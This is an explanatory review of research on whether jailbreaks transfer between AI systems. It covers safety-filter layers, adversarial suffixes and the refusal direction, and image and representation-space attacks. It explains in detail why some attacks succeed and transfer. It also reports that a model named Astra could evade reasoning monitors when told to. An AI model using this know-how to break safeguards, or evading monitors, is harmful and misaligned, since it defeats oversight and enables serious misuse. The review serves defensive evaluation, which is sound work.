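# Do the failure patterns of safety filters transfer across independently built AI systems?

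## What safety filters are and what it means for a failure to transfer

Companies that offer large language models to the public try to prevent them from helping with serious harm, such as making biological weapons or attacking computer networks. They train the model to refuse harmful requests and run separate software that checks users' inputs and the model's outputs. The term safety filter covers both the training and the software. A jailbreak is an input that gets a system to give harmful help it would otherwise refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report for one of its model families, treats it as likely that any model will have some jailbreaks.

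Most jailbreak tests examine one system at a time, so they don't show whether other systems fail in the same way. If failures transfer, a weakness found in one vendor's product is a warning to the rest, and a single jailbreak might work on many systems. If they don't, testing costs more because every product needs its own search. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, points out in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others. A jailbreak that works everywhere would help that attacker but isn't necessary if a single weak system is within reach. FAR.AI found that the cost of breaking four commercial systems differed more than a hundredfold.

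### The layers of a deployed system

A well-defended system first runs each request through an input classifier, a separate model that scores the prompt for signs of harmful intent. Anthropic's design in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) adds a classifier for outputs. The company trains both on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. OpenAI's first check is lighter. A fast classifier detects only whether a conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model reasons about the content and can block a response.

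If the prompt gets through, it reaches the main model, which may itself refuse. Developers instil this tendency through refusal training, which comes after pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns from a huge body of text. Refusal training can change a good deal between versions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

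Current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which gives developers a third place to intervene. A reasoning monitor scans that text and can stop the model's work. OpenAI runs such monitors on Astra mainly to catch unauthorised actions by the model itself, but they have become less dependable. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, and that Astra could evade the monitors when testers told it to try.

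Some filters skip the words and look at the numbers inside the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the simplest version, a linear probe. It takes the model's internal activations at a given point in the text, written $\psi_t$, and turns a weighted sum of them into a probability of harm:

$$p = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe needs almost no extra compute, because the model has already computed the activations. It is also specific to one model. OpenAI trains its activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

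The output classifier comes last and checks the answer as the model generates it. Anthropic's early version checked the answer alone, and attackers learned to have the model disguise its answers so that they looked harmless out of context. Cunningham and colleagues tested an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. People hired to attack the older pair of classifiers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. Against the exchange classifier they found 2 in 226,000, about half the rate, though with so few found, the difference could be due to chance. To reduce computation, a later version screens all traffic with a lightweight classifier and sends only about a tenth of it to a more computationally intensive one.

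A failure rate means little unless the tester states which of these layers were switched on. The jailbreak scores in OpenAI's Astra report cover the main model without its surrounding classifiers. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, from an outside group that tests models for biological risk, notes that the model occasionally gave out potentially hazardous information when the system-level safeguards were off. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* accept tests of components both individually and combined. Both kinds of test are useful, but it is hard to compare one vendor's bare model fairly with another vendor's fully protected product.

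### What can carry over

Transfer means that failures found on one system, the source, also occur on another, the target, at a higher rate than the target's general failure rate. The comparison is needed because a target that complies with half of all harmful requests would comply with about half of those that worked on the source even if there were no transfer.

An exact input, a technique or an attack category might transfer from one system to another. One part of HarmBench, a public test set, holds 1,212 prompts, each of which puts one of 300 harmful requests into one of 91 attack templates (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*). A single prompt, character for character, is an exact input. A template is a technique because it can be used with many requests. All the templates that rely on role-play, for example, form an attack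 category.

Broader claims of transfer are easier to satisfy. With enough attempts, some role-play prompt will probably succeed on almost any system, so the claim that role-play works on both A and B is not very informative without success rates. Testing whether exact inputs transfer is strictest, but exact inputs are also the easiest for a developer to block once known. A category of inputs is harder to block but more instructive, because it points to a kind of input that the safety training did not cover.

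People also confuse transferable jailbreaks with universal ones. Cunningham and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it consistently works on a majority of the harmful queries in a domain, while FAR.AI requires more than three quarters. Both definitions concern how many requests a jailbreak works on within one system, whereas transferability concerns how many systems it works on. A jailbreak can work on every chemistry question on one vendor's model and fail on all other models, while another can extract the answer to only one question but do so from five vendors' models. The field uses these terms loosely. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 report uses "transfers" to describe whether a jailbreak works on various cybersecurity tasks, which is a question about universality.

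Studies also differ in what they count as a failure. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) counts any on-topic response, whatever its quality. Chang and colleagues count any coherent response that is not a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues count an answer only if it meets at least half as many of the grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer would. These definitions can give different results because many attacks also make the model less capable. When Cunningham's group applied two disguising attacks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. The same attack on the same systems could therefore transfer by a lenient standard but not by the strict one.

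### Degrees of independence

A shared failure is more surprising the less two systems have in common. Two products built on the same base model are barely independent. Two models pretrained separately on the same data, from different random starting values, are somewhat more independent. Two models from one vendor may have different weights and training data but still share the company's safety policies and much of its safety training material. Models from different vendors are more independent still.

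Filter design does not follow this ordering. One vendor can run filters of different designs on one product, as Anthropic does when it combines a linear probe with an external classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two appear to pick up complementary signals, so that together they resist attacks better than either alone. Rival vendors can also arrive at the same design. Anthropic and OpenAI both now screen conversations first with classifiers on internal activations, which take little compute, and send suspicious ones to a model that takes more.

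Separate vendors build their models from some of the same materials. They pretrain on overlapping web text and reuse architectures. The models that Chang and colleagues studied, for example, come from a research project with no tie to Meta's products, yet they use the same building block as Meta's Llama models. Safety data also circulates between developers. Tülu 3, an openly published recipe for training after pretraining, takes its refusal examples from three public datasets. Chang and colleagues assembled a different mixture from other public collections, including one from Anthropic and two from NVIDIA, and had to discard test prompts that already appeared in the training data. Developers also train on text generated by other vendors' models. Large commercial vendors seldom publish their safety data, so it is hard to say how much they rely on these public datasets.

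There is direct evidence that models from different companies make the same mistakes, though it comes from exam questions, not jailbreaks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong, so that shared correct answers don't inflate the result. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after controlling for developer and architecture.

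One pair of models in the study, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related, so different company names are weak evidence that models are independent. The measure does not carry over to safety filters because it depends on questions having several possible wrong answers. When two filters let the same harmful request through, they have necessarily made the same error.

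### Counting joint failures

Testers have to compare filters by which prompts each one fails on. Suppose they run the same 100 harmful prompts on systems A and B, and each system fails on 30. If the failures were unrelated, B would fail on about 30% of A's 30 failures, or 9 prompts. If the testers found 24 shared failures instead, that would suggest the failures are related.

| Outcome | Expected if unrelated | Observed |
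|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 9 | 24 |
| Only A fails | 21 | 6 |
| Only B fails | 21 | 6 |
| Neither fails | 49 | 64 |

A prompt that breaks A now breaks B in 24 cases out of 30, or 80% of the time, against B's general rate of 30%. The correlation between the two sets of failures is

$$\frac{p_{AB} - p_A\,p_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}} = \frac{0.24 - 0.09}{0.21} = 0.71$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two failure rates and $p_{AB}$ is the rate of joint failure. Zero would mean unrelated failures, and 1 would mean that the systems fail on exactly the same prompts.

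Real systems rarely fail at equal rates, which makes the correlation between their failures harder to interpret. Suppose that, out of 100 prompts, A fails on 30 and B fails on only 5, all of which are among A's 30. Then every prompt that breaks B also breaks A, but only one in six of the prompts that break A also break B. The correlation is 0.35, the highest possible with these failure rates. A weak system and a strong one can therefore have a modest correlation even when the weak system shares all of the strong one's failures, so a tester should report the transfer rates in both directions.

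A high correlation can also mislead, because some prompts are harder than others for every system. Suppose that 30 of the 100 prompts are hard, with each system failing on them 89% of the time, and the other 70 are easy, with a failure rate of 5%. Suppose also that A and B fail independently within each group. Each system will then fail on about 30 prompts, and both will fail together on about 24. These results match the observed column of the table, including the correlation, even though A and B have no flaw in common except that the same prompts are hard for both. Once a tester knows that a prompt is hard, A's failure on it doesn't help predict whether B will fail.

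Chang and colleagues ran into this problem. Their models tended to refuse the plainest harmful requests and to fail under the strongest templates, so any two of them agreed to some extent regardless of their history. On the HarmBench prompts, they therefore estimated how strong each template is and how hard each request is to refuse, subtracted both, and compared what remained. A defender needs this correction to know whether two systems share a particular weakness, but an attacker doesn't, because a prompt that defeats every system is useful whatever the reason.

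The choice of prompts can also push the result the other way, because prompts picked for breaking one system tend to make every other system look better, even if all are equally weak. OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreaks for Astra by having attacker models target GPT models, and the system card notes that the older models' lower refusal rates on it are expected.

The same arithmetic applies to layers inside a single product. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, together they miss 1% when their errors are unrelated and as much as 10% when their errors coincide. OpenAI trains the model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers, "to decorrelate our safeguards". Its published figures suggest that this only partly works. On a deliberately difficult set of biology cases, the GPT-5.6 monitoring system caught 87.7% from prompts, 89.7% from responses and 94.8% overall. If all three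 figures refer to the same cases, the system missed 5.2%, compared with the roughly 1.3% expected if the misses were unrelated. Some overlap is unsurprising because both checks are part of one monitoring system.

### From image classifiers to language models

Researchers first observed transfer in image recognition. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person hardly notices, yet a classifier gets it wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested whether such alterations were specific to one network's training. They split 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits into two halves and trained networks on each. When they altered images so that one network misclassified all of them, a differently shaped network trained on the same half misclassified 26.2%, and a network trained on the other half misclassified 5.9%. Random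 noise of the same size caused errors in only 2 to 3% of cases. With larger alterations the rates rose to 98% and 43%, while the rate for noise stayed below 3%. The alterations therefore did transfer, but considerably less often when the training data differed. Transfer also depended on which network the alterations were made on, since small alterations made on the differently shaped network caused the original one to misclassify only 6.25% of images.

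*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, distinguishes transfer between models trained on the same dataset or on different parts of it, between different learning methods, and between models that perform different tasks.

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) offers a geometric explanation of transfer. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, and an adversarial example pushes an image across a boundary between them. Tramèr and colleagues found that the gap between two models' boundaries was usually smaller than the distance from an ordinary image to either boundary, so a push that goes slightly past one model's boundary tends to cross the other's too. Training a target model to resist adversarial examples widened the average gap from 0.32 to 0.63, which was too little to stop transfer when the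 push measured 5 in the same units. But they also constructed a set of digit images on which two simple kinds of model were both vulnerable to adversarial examples, yet the examples failed to transfer between them.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation for why the boundaries lie so close together. They argued that image collections contain faint patterns that people cannot see but that predict the right label. Any classifier trained for accuracy will use these patterns, and an attacker can flip them. To test this, they altered photographs slightly so that a standard network saw the wrong class, then labelled each photograph with that wrong class. To a person, the resulting collection looked entirely mislabelled. A network trained on it still classified 43.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly in a ten-class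 task, where guessing yields 10%. The better an architecture learned from the mislabelled collection, the more often adversarial examples from the original network fooled models of that architecture trained on correctly labelled photographs. On this account, adversarial examples transfer because models have data in common, although Ilyas and colleagues leave room for other causes.

Language models fail differently from these classifiers. Wei and colleagues note that a jailbreak draws out an ability that the model has and its developer wants it to withhold, rather than making the model misperceive anything. They propose two causes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other so that the rest of the training penalises refusal. The second is mismatched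 generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model has skills, such as reading unusual encodings, that it can apply to a harmful request without having learned to refuse requests in that form.

Wei and colleagues used the two ideas to design attacks on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts tested, including all 32 in a set drawn from the companies' own safety testing. The researchers concluded that larger models alone would not solve the problem, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the models they protect. A small classifier in front of a much more capable model is vulnerable because the model may understand an input that the classifier cannot.

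Both causes lie in a training procedure that all the large vendors broadly follow, which is a reason to expect the same categories of attack to work across vendors. They give little reason to expect a particular prompt to carry over, since that depends on what each model's safety training fails to cover. The experiment could not settle this because its attacks succeeded on nearly every prompt, and at that rate almost any two models will appear to fail together. The causes themselves remain conjecture. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis and says that the reasons for such failures are still not well understood. In July 2023, the same month that Wei and colleagues published, another group reported the strictest kind of transfer, in which adversarial suffixes (machine-searched strings of text added to a request)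 found using only open models also worked on commercial chatbots.

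## Adversarial suffixes: the 2023 transfer result and its re-tests

The July 2023 result comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers tried 388 harmful requests on five commercial models, first on their own and then with several suffixes found using small open models. They counted a request as a success if at least one suffix worked. Success rates varied widely.

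| Target | Vendor | Plain request | At least one suffix worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| PaLM 2 | Google | 0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | Anthropic | 0% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | 0% | 2.1% |

Claude 2 complied with only about 8 of the 388 requests, while its predecessor, Claude 1, complied with nearly half. PaLM 2's rate isn't strictly comparable with the others, because the model gave eight answers to each prompt and one harmful answer counted as compliance. A single suffix worked on either 2.6% or 37.6% of requests to Claude 1, depending on which open models the researchers had used to find it.

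Vicuna, one of those open models, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, and Zou and colleagues suggest that this may explain the high rates on OpenAI's models. If so, Vicuna and OpenAI's models were not fully independent. This link does not explain the high rate on Google's model.

### Re-tests on open and newer models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the transfer claim on 13 open models, where no vendor could have quietly patched the weakness or added a filter. They used 25 harmful instructions and made three suffixes for each source model or group of models. They measured the rise in the rate of harmful answers over the plain instructions, so each extra harmful answer adds 4 percentage points. A guard model judged the answers instead of the cruder keyword check common in earlier work.

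Suffixes from the 2023 source models had some effect on two other models, MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, the average rise was zero. The developers of all three had used preference optimization, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Most of the models that the suffixes affected had only been fine-tuned on example answers. OpenChat-3.5 was an exception, because it resisted the suffixes without preference optimization.

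A fine-tuned model can look safe in ordinary testing and still be easy to attack. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned a base Llama 2 model on the answers of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Across five sets of plain harmful requests, the copy gave harmful answers 0.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for Starling. Yet suffixes made for the copy soon worked on it, while those made for Llama-2-7B-Chat had little success against that model. The copy had acquired the original's refusals without its resistance to attack, so a vendor cannot assume that two models with matching refusal rates resist attack equally well.

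Suffixes also did not transfer between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. This is weaker evidence against transfer than it seems, because many of the suffixes barely worked on the model they were developed on. Those developed on the larger version raised its attack success rate by an average of 4 percentage points, or one instruction in 25, so there was little effect to transfer. Meade and colleagues reproduced the 2023 transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little on GPT-4. They concluded that the method does not reliably produce suffixes that work across models, but allowed that such suffixes may exist.

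A later re-test, *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025), found more transfer to GPT-4. Suffixes that succeeded 9% of the time on their source, Llama 2, succeeded 17% of the time on GPT-4, 15.5% on GPT-3.5 and 7.5% on Microsoft's small Phi-2. Rates this low are hard to interpret without knowing how often each target complies with requests without a suffix. GPT-4 complied with 8% of such requests in the 2023 experiment.

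Newer commercial models have mostly resisted adversarial text that worked on other models. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found that text that had worked on a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family transferred to larger Qwen models but largely failed outside the family. It succeeded 22 to 36% of the time on the larger Qwen models, up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These attacks were prompt injections, which hide instructions in material such as emails to hijack an AI agent, so the rates don't measure how well the models refuse harmful requests.

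### The refusal direction

The leading explanation of why some suffixes transfer starts from a finding about how models represent harmful requests. One can picture the activations that a prompt produces inside a model as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Harmful prompts tend to lie to one side of harmless ones. The refusal direction is the arrow from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one:

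$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^{\text{harmful}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j^{\text{harmless}}$$

Here each $a$ is the model's activations at one chosen layer at the end of a prompt. Adding $v$ to the activations of a harmless prompt makes the model refuse it, and subtracting $v$ makes the model less likely to refuse a harmful one. The direction therefore helps cause refusal, as well as correlating with it.

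In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) measured how one effective suffix shifted a small Qwen model's activations along the refusal direction. They added the suffix to 128 harmful instructions that the model normally refused. The activations then lay about as far along that direction as those for harmless instructions. With random suffixes, the activations stayed far along it, so adding text alone did not explain the effect.

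### What distinguishes the suffixes that transfer

One suffix on one model could not show whether this pattern was general. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues tested it on a much larger scale in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), using four open models: Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters), Vicuna (13 billion), Llama 2 (7 billion) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). For each model, they produced 10,000 suffixes, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. They tried every suffix on the 99 other requests, giving 990,000 pairs per model. Another language model judged the answers, and a human check of 2,000 of them agreed with it 98.65% of the time.

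Most of this evidence concerns transfer from one request to another within a single model. The evidence on transfer between models, which matters more for comparing vendors, comes from 9,900 pairs in each direction between Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2.

Ball and colleagues measured three properties of each pair. Refusal connectivity is how far the plain request lies along the refusal direction, written $\langle a, v\rangle$. Suffix push is how far the suffix moves the request back along that direction:

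$$\text{push} = \langle a_{\text{request}}, v\rangle - \langle a_{\text{request + suffix}}, v\rangle$$

Orthogonal shift is how far a suffix moves a request at right angles to the refusal direction. Suppose the space has only two dimensions and the refusal direction points east with length 1. A request starts 5 units east and 1 north, and a suffix moves it to 2 east and 5 north. The request's refusal connectivity is 5, its original distance east. The push is 3, the drop from 5 east to 2, and the orthogonal shift is 4, the move from 1 north to 5.

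The researchers then fitted a regression to predict which pairs would produce a harmful answer, allowing for differences in how easy each request is to break and how strong each suffix is overall. The table gives the change in the log-odds of success when one property rises by one standard deviation and the other two stay at their averages.

| Property | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 | From Llama 3.2 to Qwen 2.5 |
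|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) | −1.26 |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Push is the most consistent predictor of success. A one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplies the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and about 37 on Llama 2. For a typical request and suffix on Llama 2, that increase raises the estimated chance of success from only about 0.06% to about 2%.

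Refusal connectivity has the opposite effect, as a request that lies further along the refusal direction is harder to break. On its own, it predicted transfer only in Vicuna, but it became significant in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 2 when the regression also included push. This makes sense if the outcome depends on the request's final position, which is its starting position minus the push.

The role of orthogonal shift is less clear. By itself it predicted success in all four models, but in the joint regression its effect shrank in most of them and turned negative in Vicuna and Llama 2. Suffixes that move a request far in one direction may also tend to move it far in others.

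Ball and colleagues found only a weak tendency for a suffix made for one request to work better on requests with similar meanings. They measured similarity in two ways, with the model's own activations and with a separate language model built for comparing sentences, and neither measure explained more than 4.8% of the variation in success. The three geometric properties and their interactions explained 50 to 69% in three of the models and 19% in Llama 3.2. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. A developer who finds a suffix that works on one subject should therefore also test it on unrelated subjects.

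Between the two models, suffixes from Llama 3.2, the harder one to break, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen 2.5's suffixes did on Llama 3.2. For transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen 2.5, the three properties had much the same effects as within Qwen 2.5. In the other direction, there were too few successes for any of the effects to be statistically significant. The evidence for the account is therefore strongest where transfer is common and weakest for well-defended targets.

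It is also hard to apply to commercial products, because each model has its own refusal direction and finding that direction requires access to the model's activations. An outside tester can therefore measure how far a suffix pushes a model only if the model is open.

### From correlation to intervention

A regression alone can't show that push causes success, because some other feature of the suffix might cause both. Ball and colleagues therefore ran two kinds of experiment in which they changed the properties directly.

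The first test used Vicuna to write ten rephrasings of each request and checked whether versions with lower refusal connectivity were easier to jailbreak. They were, but only slightly. The correlation between the change in connectivity and the change in success rate was −0.08 on Qwen 2.5 and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. This is weak evidence that connectivity itself is responsible, because rewording a request also changes other things, and some of the rephrasings placed the request in a hypothetical setting.

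The second experiment changed which suffixes the search favoured. On Llama 3.2, with 20 requests, favouring larger push raised the success rate from 1.38% to 2.14% at the best of six preference strengths, with 40,000 pairs tested at each. Favouring orthogonal shift raised it from 1.45% to 2.65%, though with only 2,000 pairs per strength. In both cases, the strongest preference reduced success below the starting rate. Picking the best of six strengths somewhat overstates the gains, but they support the idea that the properties contribute to success. The researchers tested the suffixes on the model they had made them for, so the experiment doesn't show that the change would help a suffix work on another vendor's model.

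Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) also tested a defence in *AnchorRep*. They trained models to shift their representations of harmful prompts towards the refusal direction and away from another model's representations. Suffixes from other models then succeeded on Mistral-7B about 1% of the time, down from more than a third. Wertheizer and colleagues attribute transfer to similarity between whole models' representations, but transfer still fell to zero when they removed the part of the training that reduced this similarity. The remaining training included the shift towards the refusal direction and some direct training on refusals. It also made Mistral refuse 32 percentage points more of a set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests than before, compared with 4 points more under the full method. Strengthening a model's own refusals can therefore stop these suffixes, but doing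 so without refusing legitimate users is harder.

Without any such defence, success depended heavily on the target model. Wertheizer and colleagues collected suffixes from 20 source models and tried them on five targets. Excluding suffixes made for the target itself, about a third succeeded on Mistral-7B, compared with 1 to 6% on the other four. Suffixes from one Qwen model worked in 47 of 100 attempts on Mistral-7B and 5 of 100 on Meta's Llama-3-8B. Suffixes made for Llama-3-8B worked in 31 of 100 attempts on Mistral-7B but only 5 of 100 on Llama-3-8B. A vendor that hears of a suffix breaking a competitor's model therefore has good reason to test its own model, but only weak evidence about whether the suffix will work there.

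## Adversarial images: attacks that stay with one model

Many language models now accept pictures as well as text. Attackers can use a computer to alter a picture until the model answers the harmful requests that accompany it. In the largest test so far, these pictures almost never transferred between models, even though adversarial images often transfer between image classifiers and some adversarial suffixes transfer between language models.

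Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 open vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and produce text. Such a model typically has three parts. An image encoder turns each small patch of the picture into a list of numbers. A connector, a small network also called a projector or adapter, converts those lists into the format the language model uses internally for words. The language model then processes the converted patches together with the user's request. Developers usually train a new connector to join an existing encoder and an existing language model, so two models can share an encoder, a language model or both and still have different connectors.

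### Transfer among forty models

Schaeffer and colleagues built 18 of the models themselves by combining six language models with three choices of encoder, so that they could check whether shared parts help an attack to transfer. They attacked 30 models one at a time, looking for images that would work with many harmful requests. The language model Claude 3 Opus rated how harmful each answer was and how useful it would be to an attacker, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale of 0 to 100%. They also tried two specialised classifiers as judges, but dropped them because the classifiers' verdicts often differed from their own.

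Every image jailbroke the model it was made for but had little or no effect on any other, even when the models shared an encoder or a language model. This held whether or not the language model had undergone safety training, so strong refusals in the target models cannot explain the result.

The researchers then made single images against groups of eight models, since attacking several models together had helped in earlier work on classifiers and text. Each of the three images broke all eight models in its group, even on new requests, but none outside it. Breaking eight models took about as many steps as breaking one. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the images may fail to transfer because an image can take so many more forms than text. A short text suffix has roughly $10^{100}$ possible forms, while an image of the size they used has nearly $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$. With so many options,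 a search can find an image that works on eight particular models without finding a pattern that works on models in general.

Niu and colleagues had earlier reported image jailbreaks that did transfer. Schaeffer's team points out that they counted as a success any answer that did not open with a stock refusal, even nonsense, and did not report how often the targets complied without the image. When Schaeffer's team repeated one of the published examples with no image, the target gave nearly the same harmful answer. The scores of the Schaeffer team's own models also varied by about 10 percentage points by chance, more than many of the differences that Niu and colleagues reported.

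### Where transfer did appear

Attacks did transfer between closely related models. Schaeffer and colleagues compared models with the same encoder, the same language model and the same random starting values in the connector. They attacked one model and tried the resulting image on three others trained on the same data plus some more. The average harmfulness rating on those three rose from about 15% to between 40 and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model.

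An adversarial image made after a model's first pass through its training data became less effective as the model continued training on the same data. After three passes, the rating was about 40%, not far above the roughly 30% the model received without an attack.

Changing the order of training stopped transfer completely. The attacked model's connector and language model had been trained together. The target started out identical, but the researchers trained its connector alone before training both parts together, so the connector had already changed when the language model began to change. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the way a model feeds visual information into its language model is critical to transfer.

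Attacking a group of models did help when they closely resembled the target. With eight similar models in the group, the ratings on most targets came close to the maximum, though the model whose connector was trained first still resisted the attack. The researchers had no precise definition of "highly similar", so a vendor cannot use the experiment to determine in advance which models are close enough. The results suggest that a company adapting an open vision-language model should test images made for the original and for its other descendants. Images made for unrelated models are a smaller concern, at least if attackers make them this way.

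### Shared inputs and private representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proposed an explanation for the contrast with text. They distinguish input-space attacks, which change what a model receives, such as the words of a prompt, from representation-space attacks, which change the numbers the model computes from its input. They argue that input-space attacks can transfer because models trained on similar data learn to respond to inputs in similar ways, but that representation-space attacks usually fail to transfer because each model arranges its internal numbers differently.

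Their proof uses two simple networks that always give the same output. The first turns an input $x$ into a list of internal numbers $\phi(x)$ and computes a weighted sum of them:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

The second rearranges the internal numbers with an invertible matrix $Q$ and adjusts the weights to compensate:

$$\tilde{f}(x) = (Q^\top w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

Any change to $x$ affects both networks equally, so an input-space attack transfers perfectly. Now suppose that an attacker adds the same change $\delta$ directly to each network's internal numbers. The first network's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$, and the second's by

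$$(Q^\top w) \cdot \delta = w \cdot (Q\delta)$$

The two effects are equal only if $Q$ happens to preserve the part of $\delta$ that affects the output. For example, suppose each network has two internal numbers, and the first network outputs its first number. The second network stores the same two numbers in reverse order, so it outputs its second number. Adding 1 to the first number in each network raises the first network's output by 1 but doesn't change the second's.

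For larger networks, Gupta and colleagues took $Q$ to be a random rotation or reflection and considered the most damaging change of a given size. The share of the damage that carries over is then as likely to be negative as positive, and averages zero. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$, where $H$ is the number of internal values. With 4,096 values, which is common in language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this is about 1.2%. The chance that at least a tenth of the damage carries over, in either direction, is less than 3 in a billion.

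The proof assumes that the two networks agree on every input, including adversarial ones. Real models agree mostly on ordinary inputs, which isn't enough to guarantee transfer. Tramèr and colleagues constructed digit images on which attacks failed to transfer between two simple kinds of model. Many adversarial suffixes also fail to transfer, even though they are input-space attacks. The proof therefore gives a reason why input-space attacks can transfer, but no reason to expect that any particular one will. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation.

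### Tests on real models

They then compared the two kinds of attack in three settings. In the first, they trained ten image classifiers of identical design from different random starting values. Changes to the pictures worked about as well, or slightly less well, on other classifiers as on the attacked ones. Changes to the classifiers' internal numbers transferred much less, even when the researchers attacked up to seven classifiers together. Of these internal changes, those at the first layer transferred best, perhaps because the classifiers' representations had not yet diverged much.

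The second setting used eight language models in three groups, and the models within each group had the same number of internal values. The researchers inserted optimised numbers where a model normally holds its representations of words. These attacks often broke the model they were made for, but seldom affected other models. Their success against the original model varied a lot between runs.

Such attacks did transfer, often at full strength, between 13 versions of one Llama 3 model that differed only in fine-tuning. To see why, the researchers compared the models' representations of the same texts. Average cosine similarity, which measures whether two models' representations point in the same direction, was above 0.9 between the fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 between independently developed models. A second measure, centered kernel alignment, separated them less clearly, with scores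 above 0.99 for the fine-tuned versions and from about 0.4 to 0.99 for independent models. This measure compares how each model arranges a set of texts relative to one another, so rotating the whole arrangement doesn't change the score. Two networks that differ only by a rotation, as in the proof, would get a perfect score even though attacks on their internals would not transfer. Centered kernel alignment alone is therefore not a reliable way to predict this kind of transfer.

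In the third setting, Gupta and colleagues returned to the family of vision-language models Schaeffer's team had used, but attacked them with text alone. They made suffixes against pairs of models and tested the suffixes on 14 others. Success ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the target, and was higher on models that shared a language model with the attacked pair. Sharing an image encoder made little or no difference. The resistance Schaeffer's team had found was therefore specific to images, since some of the same models failed completely against text attacks.

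The researchers also bypassed the encoder and connector and optimised the numbers that enter the language model in place of a picture. These attacks did transfer between vision-language models, which supports the idea that the connector normally stops them. An attacker who can only upload pictures could not use this method, because it requires access to the model's internals.

### Is an image an input?

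The explanation depends on treating an image as an attack on a model's representations. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the work, argues that text reaches every model through a shared set of discrete symbols, while each model converts images with its own connector.

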